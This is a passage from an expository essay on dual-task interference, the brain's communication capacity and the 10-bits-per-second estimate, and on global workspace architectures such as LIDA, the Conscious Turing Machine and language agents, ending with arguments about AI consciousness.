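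As the mental task became harder, the cars wandered less when there was no wind and more when there were three patterns of gusts. In the middle wind condition, the task's difficulty had no clear effect.

Ward and colleagues explain this with two loops of control. An inner loop runs the practised routine and gets worse when people attend to it. An outer loop needs attention and takes over when conditions become unpredictable. On a calm road, attending to the numbers helps by keeping drivers' attention off the routine, but in gusts it takes attention that steering needs. The calm-road result conflicts with Salvucci's computer model of driving, in which one central processor switches between steering and other tasks. That model predicts that a second task will worsen lane-keeping even on a calm road.

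Salvucci and Beltowska did find worse lane-keeping when drivers silently rehearsed digits. Ward and colleagues point out that traffic cones lined both sides of the road in that study and may have made steering more demanding. This explanation is plausible, but they suggested it after seeing the result.

The results of *Lane keeping under cognitive load* are harder to explain with the two-loop account. Drivers under load held their lane position more steadily, even in a crosswind. Their steering also followed the wind more closely, which suggests that they were steering more actively. According to the paper, drivers protect their lane position because they know they might be distracted, and neglect other parts of driving. Participants had been told to hold a steady position, which may have encouraged them to prioritize it.

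Arousal is another possible explanation for better lane-keeping under mental load. Drowsy drivers wander more, and Markkula and Engström (2017), in *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, ask whether mental load and drowsiness are opposite ends of one scale. Load also tends to fix drivers' eyes on the road ahead, and people steer towards where they look. Several of these mechanisms may work together. Better lane-keeping is therefore strong evidence against the idea that any mental load uses up a resource that steering needs, but only weak evidence that steering improves because the driver has stopped attending to it.

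Few crashes occur in studies of ordinary drivers on real roads, so researchers often count sudden lane deviations instead. If talking makes these deviations rarer, such studies will underestimate the danger of phone calls, because a driver who stays in lane may still be slow to notice a pedestrian.

### What a routine task does to thought

The results for conversation and arithmetic don't cover mind-wandering, such as thinking about a quarrel or a shopping list, which happens on most familiar drives. Researchers call these thoughts stimulus-independent because nothing in front of the person prompts them. If a routine task uses the same channel as these thoughts, people should have fewer of them while doing it.

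John Teasdale and others found in 1993 that some tasks suppressed stimulus-independent thoughts. The results suggested that these thoughts depend on the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention in Alan Baddeley's theory. However, *Stimulus Independent Thoughts and Working Memory* (1995) notes that this evidence was not conclusive, because the task meant to occupy the central executive also interfered with other parts of working memory.

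Teasdale's group published four more experiments in 1995. In the first two, tasks that used either sounds or visual positions interfered with stray thoughts. These tasks also seemed to need the central executive, so the problem remained.

The third experiment tested the effect of practice directly. People who had already practised a memory task, or a task of keeping a pointer on a moving target, had more stray thoughts while doing it than people who had not. Both groups did the same task, so the difference probably came from how much control it still required. Practice reduced the interference but may not have removed it.

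In the fourth experiment, people tried to produce numbers in a random order. This takes control because people keep slipping into habits such as counting upwards. Their numbers were less random when their minds were wandering, so the interference ran in both directions. But Teasdale and colleagues did not determine when stray thoughts occurred, so a lapse of effort could have produced both the thoughts and the less random numbers.

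These experiments explain why learner drivers rarely daydream at the wheel, while commuters often do. The results fit the view that automatic tasks leave the workspace free. They fit the idea of a shared channel almost as well, if practice reduces how much information the task sends through it.

Evidence from driving is mixed. In Ward and colleagues' simulator, the wind had no reliable effect on how well people repeated the numbers, even when it disturbed their steering. But the easier number task was a poor test because people were nearly perfect at it. Becic and others reported in 2010 that driving impairs talking, and Ward and colleagues list their study among those that found steadier lane-keeping under load. Drivers may therefore keep their steering steady at the expense of the conversation.

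### Watching one's own hands

Paying more attention to a skilled movement can make it worse, whereas it should help if the movement merely lacked capacity. Logan and Crump showed this in 2009 in *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing*. They cued skilled typists to type either every letter of a word or only the letters that belonged to one hand. For the word "farm", a typist cued to use the left hand would type the first three letters and leave out the last.

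Typists became much slower and made more errors when the cue referred to their hands. Attending to their hands seems to have caused the disruption. It persisted in an experiment where they did not have to hold back any letters, so difficulty holding letters back does not seem to explain it. It disappeared when colours instead of hands marked the same letters. Selecting letters by colour also takes control, so a general shortage of capacity cannot easily explain the difference.

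A later experiment by Logan and Crump suggests why. They altered what typists saw on the screen, correcting some real errors and adding false ones. Memory Key's *Typing test reveals two processes in error detection* reports that typists' fingers slowed down only after real errors, whether or not the screen showed them. When asked about errors, however, the typists mostly went by the screen. The process that controls the fingers evidently has its own feedback, which typists cannot fully report. Someone who tries to supervise their fingers consciously is therefore using poorer information than that process uses.

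Attention may also slow typing by sending it back through a slow channel that practice had allowed it to avoid. A typist who types 80 five-letter words a minute presses a key every 150 milliseconds. One cycle of the workspace takes about as long, so checking every keystroke there would leave almost no time for anything else.

Skilled athletes show a similar effect. Ward and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Beilock and others asked experienced golfers to concentrate on their swing and experienced footballers to concentrate on their kick. Both groups performed worse, whereas novices benefited from thinking about their movements. Since the same instruction helped novices, monitoring does not simply use up capacity that everyone needs. Attention helps novices build the movement out of separate steps, which they still have to do.

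Three explanations of how thought affects a practised skill make different predictions:

| Explanation | Thinking of something else | Attending to the movements |
|---|---|---|
| The skill competes with thought for a channel | Harms the skill | Helps, or makes no difference |
| The skill has its own connections, which thought cannot reach | No effect | No effect |
| The skill runs better alone, but thought can disturb it | Helps, or has no effect | Harms the skill |

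The typing and sport results support the last row of the table. They also fit the reading of Shanahan's theory in which a broadcast can disturb a local routine without competing with it for capacity. Defenders of a shared channel can reply that watching one's hands is a second task, which may delay typing while the typist checks each finger. The colour experiment makes this explanation less likely, but colours may be easier to follow than hands.

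This evidence rules out the strictest version of the view that automatic tasks have their own channels. The workspace can influence an automatic task even if the task can run without it.

### What remains of the cost

Most everyday skills combine a routine with occasional decisions, and the results look less contradictory once these are separated:

| Part of the task | Effect of a mental load |
|---|---|
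| Steering on a calm, straight road | Usually steadier |
| Steering in gusts | Less steady in one experiment, steadier in another |
| Braking for a looming object | No delay found |
| Braking on instruction at brake lights | Clear delay |
| Young adults walking on level ground | Slight or undetectable |
| Older adults walking on level ground | More irregular steps |

Little or no interference remains in the routine parts, at least in healthy young adults. The interference mainly affects decisions, and people may underestimate it because decisions are rare. Suppose a driver makes one decision every ten seconds, and each occupies the central stage for 200 milliseconds. The conversation then loses 2 per cent of its time, which the driver would hardly notice. But if the conversation occupies that stage half the time, in bursts of 200 milliseconds, half of the driver's decisions have to wait,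 for 100 milliseconds on average. The driver could truthfully report that driving did not interfere with the conversation and still brake late.

It is less clear that routines withstand a mental load because they use a separate channel. A calm road requires few steering corrections, so the signals for them might fit into a shared channel alongside those for a difficult argument. By Ward and colleagues' measure, the wind's unpredictability rose from 5.9 bits in the middle condition to 23.6 in the strongest, and mental load clearly harmed steering only in the strongest. The gusts may have required deliberate control, or the extra corrections may have exceeded the capacity of a shared channel. The measure cannot distinguish between these explanations because it describes the wind, not the amount of information transmitted in the driver's brain. An experimenter could make steering carry more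 information without making it less familiar, for instance by having drivers follow a winding road that they had practised for months. If a mental load still did not harm their steering, a separate channel would be much more likely.

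## Whether the brain's long-range wiring can carry several messages at once

A driver's brain may carry signals for steering and for the words of an argument through the same region without the two competing. A tract between two areas contains many nerve fibres, so two messages can travel on different ones at the same time. They may even share fibres if the receiving neurons can separate them. Neuroscientists have proposed two main ways this could work, one based on which neurons change their firing together and the other on when they fire.

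### Patterns that cancel out

Suppose neurons A and B both send fibres to a neuron in another area, and that neuron responds to the sum of their firing rates. A and B each normally fire 20 times a second, so the sum is 40. If A speeds up to 25 and B slows to 15, the sum is still 40 and the receiving neuron's activity doesn't change. If both speed up to 25, the sum rises to 50 and its activity changes.

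Now add a second receiver, which A excites and B inhibits, so that it responds to A's rate minus B's. The same two neurons can then send each receiver its own message:

| A | B | First receiver (A + B) | Second receiver (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

In the last row, both messages arrive in full. But keeping them separate depends on the right connection strengths. If B inhibited the second receiver only half as strongly, that receiver would respond to A − B/2. Its input would then rise from 10 to 12.5 when both neurons sped up to 25, even though that message was meant only for the first receiver. Firing rates also can't fall below zero, so a very strong message to one receiver restricts what the pair can send to the other. A larger group of neurons can produce more patterns, but if there are more messages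 than neurons, the patterns have to overlap slightly, as in what researchers call superposition in language models.

The activity patterns in one brain area that affect another area make up a communication subspace, and the rest are private to the sending area. *Distributed and dynamical communication* reports that researchers have found communication subspaces in various cortical areas. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* describes the hypothesis that neurons with fibres to another area usually fire in patterns whose effects there cancel out, except when they are transmitting something.

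*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026) reproduces the main findings in a model of the visual areas V1 and V2. With samples of 30 neurons, far fewer than 30 independent patterns in V1 were enough to predict the fluctuations in V2. Predicting the activity of other neurons within V1 required more patterns. The small number of patterns needed to predict V2 could mean that little information reaches it from V1, or that the same V1 neurons have other patterns available for communicating with other areas.

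Neural activity could also look simple because the experiments are simple. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, make this point about the prefrontal cortex, which researchers often study in animals that repeat the same few choices. Neural activity in such a task will look no more complex than the task itself. Zheng and Meister imagine researchers who show monkeys only a rotating propeller and conclude that two dimensions capture most of what the visual cortex does.

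The subspace can change. In a 2025 version of the V1–V2 model, stronger feedback from V2 to V1 increased communication between them. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* models the auditory and prefrontal cortex of rats, and suggests that signals from the prefrontal cortex select information by changing the gain of neurons in the auditory cortex, which would happen before the information enters the long-range pathway. But the modellers built in the subspaces, so the simulation shows only that such an arrangement could work.

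Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, provide more direct evidence. They briefly silenced one of two visual areas in mice and recorded from the other. The set of neurons affected by the silencing changed within about a tenth of a second, although the wiring could hardly have changed in that time, so the same connections can have different effects from one moment to the next. But the mice were only watching visual stimuli, and nobody in this line of work has yet shown that two unrelated tasks can use the same neurons at once without interference.

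### Routes that open and close

The neuroscientist Pascal Fries proposed that timing can also separate messages, a hypothesis called communication through coherence. Groups of neurons alternate rhythmically between an excitable phase and an inhibited one. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* explains that an input is especially effective if it consistently arrives in the excitable phase. At 50 cycles a second, one cycle takes 20 milliseconds, so a signal that arrives 10 milliseconds off the best moment may have little effect. Two areas could be equally well connected to a third, and only the one with the right timing would influence it.

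Different rhythms might also separate signals that travel in opposite directions. In the primate visual system, influence from lower to higher areas is stronger in the fast gamma rhythm, while influence from higher to lower areas is stronger in the slower beta rhythm.

Akam and Kullmann (2012), in *Efficient “Communication through Coherence” Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, used a mathematical model to test how well such a filter could work. The filter could select one message accurately only if that message differed from the distracting ones in the strength, phase or frequency of its rhythm. Accuracy fell badly when the distractors oscillated in the same frequency band with no stable timing. For example, if a receiver follows a message at 50 cycles a second, a message at 52 will also get in twice a second, each time it drifts through the receiver's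 excitable phase. Timing can therefore keep only a few messages apart, and something has to coordinate them.

Whether the brain uses coherence this way is in doubt. *Distributed and dynamical communication* notes that gamma rhythms look regular and sustained only when researchers average many trials. When one area drives another, the second also tends to pick up the first one's rhythm, so coherence may result from communication instead of making it possible. *Top-down and bottom-up interactions rely on nested brain oscillations* (2025) describes a reappraisal along these lines that replaces coherence with resonance. In this account, a sending area communicates by shifting its activity towards the frequency at which the receiver naturally responds most.

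Even if the hypothesis is right, we can infer little from it about the fibres' capacity. A message that arrives at the wrong moment has already crossed the brain, and fails because the receiver is not ready.

### Congestion at the hubs

Both mechanisms concern only two or a few areas. In *Communication Efficiency and Congestion of Signal Traffic in Large-Scale Brain Networks*, Mišić, Sporns and McIntosh (2014) simulated message traffic across the whole cortex, using a map of the macaque cortex with 242 areas and 4,090 one-way connections. Each message had a random origin and destination, and moved from area to area at random until it arrived. An area could handle one message at a time. Others had to queue, and if the queue was full, a new arrival pushed out the oldest message.

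Traffic was heaviest in the "rich club", a set of hubs with more links to one another than their number of connections would predict. Links between hubs also carried more messages each than other links. Congestion was greatest in three places, mostly along the midline, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the region around the posterior cingulate. Mišić and colleagues see this as more support for earlier proposals that the hubs form a backbone for traffic between regions, much like Shanahan's connective core.

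The macaque network lost more messages than randomly rewired networks with the same number of connections at every area, but it delivered the rest faster. As traffic increased, the average delivery time fell in all the networks because the slow messages were lost. An experimenter who timed only the successful deliveries would have thought the system was coping well.

Some hubs had less traffic than their connections would suggest. These included the areas a driver needs for steering, which control eye movements, track objects and guide actions towards them. Mišić and colleagues speculate that the wiring keeps traffic low in these areas so that an animal can respond quickly to its surroundings. If the same is true of people, a driver's steering signals might cross the core with little delay even during an absorbing argument.

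The simulation cannot show that the brain has a limited core, because the modellers assumed that each area handles one message at a time. If neurons can send several patterns at once, as in the example with A and B, the queues might be much shorter or not form at all. Real signals also don't wander at random, and sensory areas probably send more than they receive. Mišić and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other ways of routing messages. In the model, the queues formed in the areas, while the connections between them had no limit.

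### Several routes to the same place

Signals can avoid a congested brain region if there is another route. Griffa, Mach and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for increased parallel information transmission in human brain networks*, looked for alternative routes in 100 people, nine macaques and ten mice. For each pair of brain regions, they found the five shortest routes through the wiring, then used scans of resting brains to judge which could be carrying information.

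Their test relies on a theorem, the data processing inequality. When a message passes along a chain of regions, and each region receives information about the source only from the one before it, that information can be lost along the way but never gained. If the activity of region 1 shares 0.6 bits of information with region 2 and 0.4 bits with region 3, a route from 1 through 2 to 3 is possible. If region 1 shared only 0.3 bits with region 2 but still 0.4 bits with region 3, that route would fail the test, because region 3 would have had to get some of its information elsewhere.

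The typical pair of regions had 1.52 usable routes in humans, 1.33 in macaques and 1.40 in mice. The difference was small, and the ranges overlapped a great deal. It was larger for routes between sensory or attention regions and regions involved in control and internal thought, where human scores were about 30 per cent higher.

Griffa and colleagues measured "parallel transmission" by counting the routes between the same two brain regions, not the number of different messages sent at once. They suggest that these routes may carry redundant copies of one signal to make it more reliable. If people do use more copies than monkeys, their long-range messages may even take up more of the wiring.

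The method also can't show which way information flows, so a region that sends the same signal to two others may look like a relay between them. And the difference between species may have more to do with brain size than with anything specifically human. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* found that the wiring of larger brains is better suited to messages that spread along many paths, while the wiring of smaller brains is better suited to messages that follow the shortest path. Still, multiple routes weaken one argument for a shared core. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* points out that judging a network by the number of steps between its nodes assumes each message takes a single path. If signals spread over several paths, a junction at capacity need not stop them.

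### Ten bits per second

None of the evidence so far quantifies the information that the brain transmits. Zheng and Meister quantified the information in people's behaviour, and concluded that the rate is about 10 bits per second whatever people are doing.

Their main example is a fast typist who copies a text at 120 words a minute. A keyboard with 32 equally likely keys would give 5 bits per keystroke, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. The rate is therefore

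2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister said that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

The general formula is

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*),

where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is what remains of it for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For a perfect performance, the second term is zero. Only differences that matter to the task count as different actions. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of pressing a key slightly harder, which adds nothing to the rate because the text stays the same.

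People take in information at similarly low rates even when their movements aren't timed, so slow fingers do not explain the figure of about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. One champion inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds. Because a cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, he took in 11.8 bits per second. A record holder who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second. Some other estimates are higher, including 39 for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, though the speech estimate ignores much of the redundancy in language. "About 10" is therefore best read as somewhere between 5 and 50.

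That is still tiny compared with what neurons can transmit. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can send 1.6 billion bits per second, and that the million fibres of the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million. A neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, but at about 2 bits per spike it transmits roughly 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person.

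### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. With those included, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

To use invented numbers, if a walker adjusted ten joints ten times a second, and each adjustment was an independent choice among eight positions (3 bits), the rate would be 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits per second. Real joints move together and predictably, so the true rate would be lower, but it could easily exceed 10 bits per second.

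Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning about the world. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if the kittens learned this perfectly, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good argument against the idea that the brain unconsciously stores everything it sees, but it does not answer Sauerbrei, because keeping one's balance requires a constant flow of information that nobody needs to store. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Zheng and Meister themselves distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from a slow "inner brain" that controls behaviour. Sauerbrei mostly objects to describing the inner brain's rate as the rate of the whole person.

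The estimate leaves out things like the driver's small steering corrections, so we can't infer from a limit of 10 bits per second on the argument whether steering has to fit within that limit too.

A behavioural information rate can set a minimum, but not a maximum, for how much information the brain carries. If 10 bits per second get from the page to a typist's fingers, then by the data processing inequality the stages in between must together carry at least that much. A pathway may also carry far more information than ever affects the text. We also can't tell from a rate measured on one task how many tasks can run at once. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between sensation and behaviour would be smaller "if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel", and called why people can't "a deep mystery".

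A better test of a common limit would be to add up the rates of two tasks done together, and Allport's pianists come close to providing one. They repeated speech at 150 words a minute, which is 12.5 bits per second by the calculation used for the typist, while sight-reading music, with no loss on either task. The rate for the music has to be added to the 12.5. This suggests that the limit on a single task is not a fixed total for the whole person, although the estimates are so rough that a total of 20 or 25 bits per second would not be far from the single-task limit.

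### Wires, selection or receivers

The capacity of the brain's long-range wiring is the least likely source of the limit. Suppose a tract has a million fibres, like the optic nerve, and each carries an independent 10 bits per second. The tract can then carry 10 million bits per second. Even if the brain's internal message for each step of an argument were 100,000 times richer than the words spoken, it would use only a tenth of that capacity. Real fibres are partly redundant and every spike uses energy, so the usable capacity is smaller. But it would have to be smaller by a very large factor before the tract could no longer carry the messages for steering and talking at the same time.

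The number of receiving neurons is not an obvious limit either. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit that makes simple perceptual decisions with 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. But receivers can lack the right connections. In the two-neuron example, crosstalk appeared as soon as one connection had the wrong strength. Practice may correct such errors. That would fit Garner and Dux's finding that people whose brain patterns for two tasks grew more distinct became better at combining the tasks. An unfamiliar task has to use existing connections, so its messages are more likely to reach neurons that are processing something else.

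That gives the brain a reason to let only one unfamiliar task through at a time, and the evidence suggests that selection is the limit for tasks that need a decision. In Zylberberg's router, too, the second task waited for a control signal while its connections were idle. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly identified the neural resource behind the bottleneck. They suggest that much of the inner brain may be machinery for switching quickly between thousands of small tasks, such as checking a mirror and then reading a road sign. This is speculative, but it would explain how a brain with so much wiring could still do only one thing at a time.

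Selection and reception are hard to tell apart because selection often works by changing what the receivers respond to. Recording from both ends of a long pathway while an animal does two tasks could help distinguish them. If the sending area produced a distinct pattern for each task but only one pattern affected the receiving area, the brain would be selecting between messages that the pathway could have carried together. If both patterns reached the receiving area and then interfered with each other, the conflict would be in the receivers.

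## Artificial architectures built around a workspace

Neuroscientists have to infer where messages compete in a brain, but the designer of an artificial system can follow a message from start to finish. Several researchers have built or specified systems based on global workspace theory. They had to decide whether messages that stay out of the workspace use anything that broadcast messages need, so their designs show which arrangements are possible, though they can't show how the brain works.

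### LIDA

Stan Franklin developed LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) with Baars and others. It is a cognitive architecture, a general plan for an artificial mind. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* describes two software agents based on it. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues (2022) explain how LIDA could handle skilled activities such as driving.

LIDA keeps a model of the current situation. Small programs called attention codelets search the model for particular kinds of content. When a codelet finds a match, it forms a coalition with that content. The coalition with the highest activation wins, and LIDA broadcasts its content to every module. One module then proposes actions that suit the content, and the action selection module picks from them. Each cycle lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds in humans, according to Kronsted and colleagues, and successive cycles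 overlap.

In one example, a man called Sam drives to work in heavy traffic. After he brakes, the new distance to the car ahead wins the competition, LIDA broadcasts it, and action selection restarts his routine for following a car. The information that determines how hard he presses the accelerator goes directly from his senses to the plan that controls his foot, without entering the workspace.

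These two messages don't compete for the broadcast. Until 2022, however, LIDA could select only one action at a time, so automatic and deliberate actions had to take turns. Kronsted and colleagues then added a second selector for automatic actions, which runs in parallel with the first. In a practised sequence, each action now triggers the next.

Some competition remains. Every action, even an automatic one, creates a codelet that looks for the action's expected result and brings it to the workspace, where Kronsted and colleagues say it is very likely to win the competition for broadcast. Sam's routine driving would therefore keep interrupting his thoughts, and these interruptions would resemble the brief conscious episodes that Baars suggested looking for. When another car veers into Sam's lane, an alarm skips the competition for broadcast, and he swerves about 100 milliseconds before he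 becomes aware of the danger. But in action selection, the swerve still has to win against whatever else he was about to do.

LIDA thus gives automatic tasks their own channels but also has a scheduler, which fits the view that tasks interfere only where they overlap or have to wait. Kronsted and colleagues had not yet programmed or tested the 2022 design, so it doesn't show how much Sam's driving and thinking would interfere with each other.

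### The Conscious Turing Machine

*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) describes a mathematical model with 2²⁴ processors, or nearly 17 million. At every clock tick, each processor submits a chunk, a short message with a number that indicates its importance. The chunks compete in pairs, as in a tennis tournament. After 24 rounds, one chunk reaches short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors.

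In one version, a chunk's chance of winning is proportional to its score. If three chunks scored 6, 3 and 1 and all the others scored zero, they would win 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. A new competition starts every tick, so short-term memory receives a new chunk every tick, but each chunk takes 25 ticks to travel from its sender to the other processors. At ten ticks a second, that is 2.5 seconds, which is far too slow for steering.

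Processors can communicate faster through direct links, but the machine starts with none. If chunks from a vision processor and a steering processor reach short-term memory on consecutive ticks, the machine links the two processors, which can then communicate without short-term memory. Blum and Blum give the example of learning to ride a bicycle, which at first requires mostly conscious communication and later relies on links until an obstacle appears. A driver built this way could steer using links while short-term memory broadcasts the steps of an argument.

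The two kinds of message use different channels but still share the processors' time. Each processor has essential work and must spend part of its remaining time on every broadcast, generally more for more important chunks. Suppose a steering processor spends 70 per cent of its time on essential work and 20 per cent on messages from its links. A broadcast that needs 5 per cent fits in the time left, but one that needs 15 per cent leaves too little time for the links. A strongly negative chunk can force a processor to abandon some of its essential work. An upsetting argument could therefore disturb steering even though the link from the vision processor was free. Similarly, in Shanahan's theory, a vivid memory of a quarrel could disturb a commuter's step.

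The design also reproduces the experience of only half remembering a drive. Every processor stores all the broadcasts it receives, but Blum and Blum decided against storing messages sent over links because one processor could have almost 17 million links. The machine might therefore be unable to explain fully why it had turned the wheel.

The Conscious Turing Machine's capacity limit is also a design choice. Blum and Blum acknowledge the traditional estimate that people can hold about seven chunks in short-term memory, but give their machine one for simplicity. They do not link every processor to every other, partly because that would take 2⁴⁸ links, or about 280 trillion, while the tournament and broadcast lines together need only about 50 million. The machine is the clearest example of the view that automatic tasks have their own channels, because it has one channel for broadcasts and many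 private links.

### A few slots instead of many links

Anirudh Goyal and colleagues proposed a shared workspace for neural networks in 2021. The network's modules compete to write to a small number of memory slots, which all the modules can then read. If the slots replace all direct links between modules, a message that isn't written to a slot stays in the module that produced it.

Suppose there are 20 modules and 4 slots. Linking every module directly to every other takes 20 × 19 = 380 one-way links. If the modules communicate through the slots instead, each module needs one link to write to each slot and one to read from it, which makes 2 × 20 × 4 = 160 links. In general, *n* modules need *n*(*n* − 1) links to connect directly and 2*nk* links to connect through *k* slots.

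| Modules | Direct links | Writes and reads with 4 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72 | 72 |
| 20 | 380 | 160 |
| 200 | 39,800 | 1,600 |

The saving depends on having few slots. With 20 modules and 10 slots, the total would be 400, more than with direct links. But having few slots also delays messages. If all 20 modules have a one-slot message to send, 4 slots need five rounds to carry them all, whereas direct links could deliver them at once.

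The limit here is meant to save connections, whereas Baars attributed the limit in people to a need for consistency. Four slots would not guarantee consistency, because two of them could hold contradictory messages unless the designer added a rule to prevent this.

A network of this kind is built on the view that all long-distance traffic shares one limited core. If seeing and steering are separate modules, they need a slot whenever they communicate, however much practice the network has had, but practice could reduce how often they need one. *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that stores the order of past broadcasts. If three broadcasts once followed one another, the module can respond to the first by retrieving the third, so the system reaches the same result in two cycles instead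 of three. Like the faster processing that Dux and colleagues inferred from their brain scans, this would reduce interference without giving the practised task its own channel.

### Whether the limit covers all traffic or only broadcasts

Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness in 2023, based on several scientific theories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, quote the four that come from global workspace theory:

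- The system has specialised modules that can work in parallel.
- It has a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and requires selective attention.
- The workspace makes its contents available to all the modules.
- Attention depends on the system's current state, so the workspace can call on one module after another to carry out a complex task.

The second indicator requires the workspace to have less capacity than the modules that feed it have together. It does not limit traffic outside the workspace. Suppose 20 modules produce 200 items per cycle, the workspace accepts 4, and private links carry another 150. The system meets the requirement as well as it would without the links. By this standard, private links do not disqualify LIDA or the Conscious Turing Machine.

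*Mind the gap*, a 2014 paper on creativity, reads the theory more strictly, interpreting Baars as saying that processes exchange information only through the workspace. On that reading, the Conscious Turing Machine would no longer count as a workspace architecture once any of its processors formed a direct link, and neither would people if any of their practised skills rely on direct connections between specialised processes. The stricter reading also conflicts with *Global Workspace Dynamics*, co-written by Baars, which suggests that a broadcast can lead to a task-specific pathway. The limit therefore more plausibly applies only to broadcasts.

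Private links between processors can break a workspace's capacity limit if there are enough of them. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, include a capacity limit among their six markers of a workspace. They require that admitting one message should prevent others from having comparable influence during the same cycle. A link between two processors does not break this rule. But a processor linked to nearly all the others could send them all the same message at once, which would amount to a second broadcast, even though short-term memory still held only one chunk.

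Tait and colleagues also argue that a genuine workspace must be a necessary bottleneck for the tasks that depend on it, so disabling it should damage several abilities. If a system with many private links performed as well as before, that would suggest its workspace did very little. But the result depends on which tasks the researchers choose. If practised steering bypasses the human workspace, a driver whose workspace stopped working might still stay in lane but be unable to continue the argument. A test of steering alone would then lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the driver had never had a workspace. Unfamiliar tasks would make a fairer test, because neither people nor machines have had a chance to build private links for them.

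### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is correct, some language agents may already be conscious, and engineers could easily make them so if they are not. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to interpret what it observes, form plans and choose actions. Their argument covers both conscious access and phenomenal consciousness, meaning experience itself.

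Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2023 project by Park and others, whose agents live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records its observations, beliefs and plans in a single file. Everything goes into this file without competition, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these agents are probably not conscious. They propose a version with separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace. A program regularly selects 50 items that may enter the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest for importance, relevance and recency. The workspace uses these items to form coherent plans and choose actions, then sends the results back to the modules for beliefs, desires and plans.

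The agent's modules have no direct links between them, so in this respect it has a shared core. But its workspace is so large that the position of the car and the next step of an argument could easily enter together. If the designers reduced the workspace's capacity from 50 to 1, the agent would have to alternate between driving and arguing. How much worse it performs when doing two tasks at once would therefore depend on a number that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose only to make their example concrete.

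They do not think the size of the workspace matters for consciousness. They ask readers to imagine that a person's working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and argue that this person would surely be "superconscious" rather than unconscious. This is a good argument against requiring a particular small capacity. It is weaker against the indicator that Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed, because ten thousand items could still be far fewer than the person's specialised processes produce. A better test would be to imagine a workspace that takes in everything from every module. Nothing would then have to compete for entry, and it is much less obvious whether such a system would be conscious.

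Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions would exclude that system because they require items to compete for entry through a bottleneck. The bottleneck limits how much can enter at a time, but not how much the workspace can hold. If nothing were removed, their agent's workspace could contain 1,000 items after 20 rounds of selection. For readers who want a fixed capacity, they suggest ranking old and new items together and keeping only the top 50.

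Tait and colleagues looked for workspace markers in GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They found at most partial evidence in the underlying models and stronger evidence when these models were connected to tools and memory. The evidence was much stronger still in five larger designs that add a shared state and a way of selecting what enters it. They regard such markers as a reason for caution in how people treat these systems but not as proof of consciousness.

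### Objections to inferring consciousness from a limit

Channels with limited capacity are common in engineering. In early office networks, many computers shared one cable, which could carry only one message at a time and delivered it to all of them. Hardly anyone would call such a network conscious. It fails the fourth indicator because the cable cannot call on one computer after another to solve a problem, and this failure, rather than the cable's capacity, rules the network out.

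Even the full set of conditions may be too easy to meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an imaginary network of five neurons. Two respond to different inputs, one controls entry to a tiny workspace, one processes what enters and sends signals back to the two input neurons, and one moves a robotic limb. This network nearly meets their conditions, and a few more neurons might be enough to meet them fully, yet it seems absurd to call it conscious. They reply that most functional theories of consciousness face the same problem. They also suggest that consciousness may require something more, such as the ability to think or a point of view, which a language agent could have and a tiny network could not. This is reasonable, but it means that having a workspace would not be enough for consciousness.

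Another problem is that the evidence for the theory comes mainly from comparisons within people. Researchers compare a digit that someone sees with one that the same person misses, and the person is conscious in both cases. A workspace might therefore determine which information becomes conscious in a creature that is already capable of experience, without giving that capability to a machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that someone could raise this objection against any theory developed outside the study of artificial systems. They are right, but this doesn't provide the missing evidence about machines.

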